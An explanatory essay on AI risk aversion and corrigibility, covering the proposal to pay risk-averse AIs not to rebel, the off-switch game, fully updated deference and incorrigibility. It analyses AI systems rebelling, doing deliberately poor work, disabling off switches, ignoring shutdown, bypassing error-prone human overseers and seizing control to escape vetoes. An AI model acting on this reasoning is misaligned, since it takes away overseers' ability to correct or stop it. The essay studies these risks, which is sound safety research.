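A cautious user can still want her agent to be neutral about small risks. Suppose she gives it 1,000 independent tasks. In each, it can choose a method that certainly gains 9 or one that is equally likely to gain 0 or 20. If it always chooses the first method, she ends up with 9,000. If it always chooses the second, she gets 10,000 on average, and the probability that she ends up with less than 9,000 is below 0.1%.

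A developer whose agents do millions of small tasks for many customers has even more reason to want risk neutrality. But each customer may see only a few of those tasks. If one of them loses an important document, the developer's good average doesn't make up for it, because gains on other tasks offset a loss only when they go to the person who bore it.

The averaging also fails if the tasks go wrong together. Copies of a language model share the same training, so they may all misread an instruction in the same way. In the extreme case, all 1,000 gambles depend on one coin toss, and the user is equally likely to get 0 or 20,000. If her utility is concave enough, she should prefer the certain 9,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two results raises the standard deviation of the total from about 316 to about 3,180.

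The right amount of caution depends on the whole group of agents, not only on the single task. A step that looks too small to check may need a check if thousands of copies are about to take it at once. A developer can also let a few copies try a new method and watch the results before the others use it, for the same reason that it is worthwhile for an oil company to drill one well before deciding on the next.

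### Training AIs to be cautious about their own wealth

Developers might also want an AI to be cautious for reasons unrelated to its tasks. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AIs to be risk averse in resources such as money and computing power. The aim is to protect humans if an AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

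Suppose a misaligned AI thinks that it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. If it values resources linearly, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to aim for CARA utility instead, in which attitudes to a gamble of fixed size don't change with wealth. Their example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI owns. If a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, rebelling is therefore worth at most 0.5.

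Now suppose humans offer the AI x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 if x is more than 100·ln 51, or about 393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. In general, if p is the AI's probability of a successful rebellion, q its probability of payment, and r its coefficient of risk aversion, the offer must exceed

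(1/r) · ln(q/(q − p)).

If the AI thought payment was 90% likely, an offer of $82 would be enough. If it thought payment was 50.1% likely, it would need about $622. If it thought payment was no more likely than a successful rebellion, no offer could guarantee its cooperation when the prize for rebelling could be arbitrarily large.

The $394 is the present value of all the payments, equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year. Forethought recommends paying much more, in case humans have misjudged the AI's caution or its trust in them, and because it may be wrong not to pay an AI whose interests matter morally.

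Too much risk aversion would be dangerous. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With r = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of about 0.09 and cooperating about 0.50, so it cooperates. With r = 0.1, the first $10 provides most of the utility it could have. Stealing then has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so it steals. An AI with much less risk aversion could still be manageable. With r = 0.000001, it would be almost neutral about bets of $1,000, and an offer of about $3.94 million would secure its cooperation.

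An AI that is cautious about its own money can still take sensible risks with its employer's. Forethought compares it to a hedge-fund trader, who may be careful with her own savings but takes risks with the fund's money because her bonus rewards it. Payment might also stop a misaligned AI from deliberately doing poor work. In one example, completing a task would cut the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-averse AI would do the task for about $2, while one with linear utility would want nearly 2% of the universe.

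This works best when humans can recognise good work. If they can't, as with much research on AI safety, they may pay for bad work. Forethought suggests auditing some of the work closely, or paying for it years later, when people are better able to judge it. Paying later requires the AI to believe that someone will still honour the promise.

A very powerful AI might be so sure of winning that it would rebel whatever humans offered. Forethought accepts this and proposes making deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their misalignment and help make later systems safe. The proposal therefore gives people time, but if they don't use it well, a cautious AI may simply rebel later, when it is more likely to succeed.

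An outsider might try to buy the AI's services. Once the offers reach several hundred dollars, an AI with r = 0.01 cares almost entirely about the chance of being paid. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of any amount, however large, from the outsider. This protects a developer with a good record of paying, but an outsider could bribe the AI cheaply if the AI trusted the outsider more than the developer to pay.

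The AI's caution might also make it refuse an instruction that slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe it is strongly averse to. Forethought replies that the AI could use its pay to make a catastrophe less bad, and would often accept some extra risk in return. If it were 90% sure it could do this, it would tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk. To follow an instruction that raised a tiny risk a thousandfold, it would need to be more than 99.9% sure. The reply is therefore incomplete, and Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining this kind of caution with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

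A clever AI could remain cautious even if that means preferring $394 to a nearly equal chance of the universe, which may seem absurd. CARA preferences satisfy the four axioms behind expected utility, so the usual money-extracting trades don't work against them. Expecting many repetitions doesn't undermine them either. A CARA agent with r = 0.03 values an even chance of 0 or 20 at 8.52, so it prefers a sure 9. It values 1,000 independent gambles like this at about 8,520, so it prefers a sure 9,000. This attitude would be costly for the user with 1,000 tasks, but it gives copies of the AI no reason to agree to gamble together.

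The main doubt is whether training an AI to be risk-averse would work. Developers can safely train it on small bets, but they can't offer it a real chance to take over the world and correct it afterwards. An AI that already had other plans might also pretend to be cautious until it got that chance. Forethought answers that risk aversion is simple, easy to reward accurately and quick to learn, so an AI might acquire it before it could pretend. In one experiment, GPT-4o learned to choose cautiously between gambles after a single pass through 32 examples.

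Forethought suggests training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and then testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. In early experiments by Thornley and others, the caution that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. These results are encouraging, but the high stakes were hypothetical, and models may be less cautious when the stakes are real.

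## What remains for an agent with ample computing power

An AI that developers train to be cautious may later run on far more computing power. Whether it stays cautious depends on where its caution comes from. More computing power makes planning faster and calculations more accurate, but it doesn't reveal how a hidden coin has landed or change what the AI values.

### What a faster processor changes

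An agent that refuses a gamble only because planning for both results takes too much effort will accept it once planning takes little effort. But if its gambles interact, 20 more of them can multiply the number of plans by about a million, enough to cancel a millionfold gain in speed.

Ample computing power reduces estimation error only to the extent that the error comes from calculation. The little-known option whose estimate was corrected from 10 to 7 might be an oil field. If better computer models cut the error variance from 9 to 4 and the estimate stayed at 10, the corrected value would rise to about 8.2. If the remaining error comes from unsampled rock, the owner must drill to reduce it further.

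kilobug's paperclip agent has computing power to spare, yet it still refuses the first bet if it expects the second before the coin lands. kilobug noted that only an omniscient agent would avoid the problem, and that such an agent would never gamble at all, because probabilities only describe what an agent doesn't know.

Some gambles are uncertain only because the agent hasn't finished a calculation. A coding agent that waits an hour to learn whether its change passes the tests might wait only a minute if it could run them on 60 processors at once. The code already determines the result, so more computing power reveals it sooner. More computing power won't reveal the result of a coin toss early unless the agent has measured how fast the coin is moving and spinning.

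Computing power doesn't change the square-root agent's preference for a sure 26 over an even chance of 0 or 100. But the curvature of an agent's utility can also come from its circumstances, which a capable agent may be able to change. The tenant who can't afford to lose £400 might find a cheap loan, a lodger or a landlord who accepts late payment. Losing the £400 would then hurt her less, although her basic values would be the same.

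### When the surviving reasons disappear

Missing information and concave utility can therefore keep even a very capable agent cautious. But an agent whose utility is linear in its payoffs has no reason to dislike their spread. It may still lose by having to wait for a result, as the diner does when she has to choose a utensil. That loss disappears if the same choice in the meantime is best for every result.

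An agent can also hedge by taking a second gamble that offsets the first. Suppose the paperclip agent has accepted bet 1, which will leave it with 9 or 27 paperclips. Someone offers to take 9 paperclips from it if it wins and give it 9 if it loses, so that it has 18 for certain. If it then accepts bet 2, its expected utility is 4.49, compared with 4.19 if it refuses bet 1 and accepts bet 2. A hedge that costs 2 paperclips would leave the agent with 16, the same as refusing bet 1, so it should accept bet 1 if it can hedge for less. Paying a small price to see the coin early would also solve the problem.

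Great wealth can remove both reasons for risk aversion. For square-root utility, the Arrow-Pratt formula gives a risk premium of σ²/(4w), which falls as wealth w rises. For CARA utility, the premium is rσ²/2, which doesn't depend on wealth. A gamble with a standard deviation of 10 has the following premiums.

| Wealth | Premium with square-root utility | Premium with CARA utility (r = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
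| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

If the paperclip agent had 10,000 paperclips, it would accept bet 2 whether it had won the coin toss, lost it or not yet learned the result. Bet 2 gains 11 paperclips on average, and its risk premium would be only about 0.04. Since the result of the toss couldn't change the agent's decision, learning it early would be worth nothing.

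Wealth helps only if the stakes don't grow with it. For an agent with 10,000 paperclips, a gamble with a standard deviation of 1,000 has a risk premium of 25. That is 0.25% of its wealth, the same share as a premium of 0.25 for an agent with 100 paperclips. Even if the diner were wealthy, she wouldn't know which meal is coming, though she could pay someone to bring both utensils.

CARA utility suits Forethought's plan to pay AIs for cooperating, because the payment needed doesn't depend on how much the AI already owns. An AI with square-root utility might become less cautious as it accumulated money.

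### The off-switch game

Sometimes the fact an agent lacks is what a person wants. Russell has argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show that an AI can still have a reason to let a human switch it off if it is trying to give her what she wants and isn't sure what that is.

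In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or veto it. She knows U and vetoes the action if U is negative. The robot's payoff is the same as hers.

Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, she will allow the action when it is worth 10 and veto it when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth 6. The gain of 4 is the value of the information in her decision. In general, waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0, so the gain over the robot's best alternative is

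E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. But it shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

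Utility is linear here, so the robot waits only to gain information. If more computing power lets it work out what she wants from her past behaviour, it has less reason to wait.

Suppose the human also makes mistakes, choosing wrongly with probability e whether or not the action is good. If the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10(p − e), and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). When p is above one half, the robot should wait only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let its only passenger, a toddler on the way to preschool, switch it off.

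Designers might try to preserve the robot's deference by making it less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful. The robot loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, which suggests that oversight is harder to maintain for AIs that make complex decisions.

A robot can also misunderstand the human's answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If a bad phone line swaps yes and no more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob should book without asking.

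Neth adds that updating exactly on evidence is so hard that even an AI with ample computing power might only approximate it. Such an AI could still have Ann's reason to refuse free information. This doesn't undermine the simplest off-switch game, because the human's veto takes effect without any inference by the robot. It matters more for an assistant like Rob, who has to interpret an answer and then act on it.

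### When each side knows something different

The argument for waiting is also weaker if the AI knows things the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has code for deleting a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following payoffs.

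| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. Even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant's goals match hers exactly, the assistant does better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking, which raises the average to 1.75.

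If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could leave every decision to her, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that allowing limited communication or giving the human more information can make an AI defer less. They also prove that an AI never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. A capable AI that collects information widely may come close to this condition.

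### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Suppose the human in the first example errs 20% of the time, so waiting is worth 4. If the robot could disable the switch and then learn the action's true value at a loss of 1, doing so would be worth 5.

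*Problem of fully updated deference* generalizes this into an objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty about its goal. Once the AI has learned all it can about the goal, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown so that it can pursue the goal later.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that thinks humans want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to switch it off, and it concludes that blue was wrong. Suppose that guessing between the other two goals would achieve, on average, half of what is possible, and that humans would achieve 60% if the AI let them switch it off. The AI would then prefer shutdown to guessing. But it expects to achieve 100% if it can resist shutdown, find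 out which of the two goals is right and pursue it, even though the humans may want neither.

Russell replied that this AI starts with a bad set of possibilities. A well-designed AI would give some probability to every goal that humans might have, and would ask permission and act cautiously while it was unsure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that an AI can stop asking before it is certain. It will stop when it expects to lose more by getting further information than it would gain from having it, and will then pursue whatever is best on average across the goals it still considers possible. The off-switch game supports this answer, because a robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.1 by waiting and won't wait if it would lose more than that from the delay.

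Russell also argued that staying switched on is an action that humans might object to, for example if the AI is blocking a railway line. The AI should let them veto that too, unless it is sure that continuing to observe is harmless. He added that an AI whose final goal differed from theirs by only 0.1% would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts would. Yudkowsky expects much larger errors from any learning rule people currently know how to specify. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement seems to depend on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence would correct.

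A programming error could have this effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can gain at most 2 for its user. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot mistake a large loss for a large gain, and an independent 50% chance that the user's preferences make the error matter. If both happen, the robot ignores her command to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The combined probability is 5%, so this lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain.

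If programmers instead make the robot always obey the shutdown command, the user can get an average payoff of 0.9. A faulty robot might still avoid situations in which she can give the command. Russell's reply describes a well-built AI, but people most need an off switch when they have built the AI badly, so Carey's example is still a strong argument against relying on uncertainty alone.

Making the AI believe that it can never learn its true goal doesn't solve the problem, because if human behaviour gives no information about the goal, the AI has no reason to let humans decide. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that AIs that care about human preferences should defer to humans, since human interference is credible evidence of those preferences. But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving an AI the aim of satisfying human preferences is an unsolved problem.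 It proposes modifying whatever goal an AI has so that the AI accepts shutdown.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that shutdown commands should have strict priority over all other tasks. An AI's reason to obey would then not weaken as it learned more. But strict priority violates the continuity axiom, because no benefit from other tasks could make up for even a tiny increase in the chance of disobeying.

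### What stays unpredictable

Even an AI that had learned everything about human wishes would face other uncertainties. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days. More computing power can make better use of existing measurements but can't replace missing ones.

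Other agents can be unpredictable on purpose. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. A player whose choices follow a pattern will lose to an opponent who can detect it, so each has reason to toss a coin. Against a coin toss, no amount of computing power gives a player more than an even chance. An agent's rivals may also have ample computing power, and planning around hidden facts can remain intractable even for a very fast computer. A capable agent may therefore still have to act before it learns something important, which may give it reason to avoid some gambles.

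### Control as a form of insurance

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by taking control of whatever it can't predict, and risk aversion can give it a motive to do so. Suppose an AI with square-root utility thinks there is a 90% chance that humans will pay it 100 and a 10% chance that they will pay nothing. Its expected utility is 9, the same as that of a sure 81. If it can spend 15 to take control of the payments, it will have a sure 85. This has a utility of 9.22, so the AI takes control. An AI with linear utility wouldn't, because it would be giving up an average of 90 for a sure 85.

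The motive is weaker if the attempt might fail. If failure would leave the AI with nothing, it will try only if its chance of success is above about 97.6%. Its caution therefore restrains it only until it is nearly sure to win, which is why Thornley and MacAskill recommend making deals with earlier, weaker AIs. More reliable payment also weakens the motive. If the AI is 95% sure that humans will pay, cooperating has an expected utility of 9.5, and it won't spend 15 on control even if success is certain.

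Human oversight is one of the uncertainties an AI might want to remove. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal. For example, suppose the robot in the off-switch game thinks the human vetoes 10% of its proposals at random. Waiting for her is then worth 1.8 instead of 2, because her vetoes don't depend on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a veto to a lightning strike.

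*The Veto Variable* accepts that oversight can benefit an AI that is suitably unsure of its goal and regards human decisions as good evidence about that goal. An AI that cares only about its own wealth doesn't meet this condition, because it is already certain of its goal. Making it more risk-averse about money would not make it value a human veto, and could make it willing to pay more to escape one.
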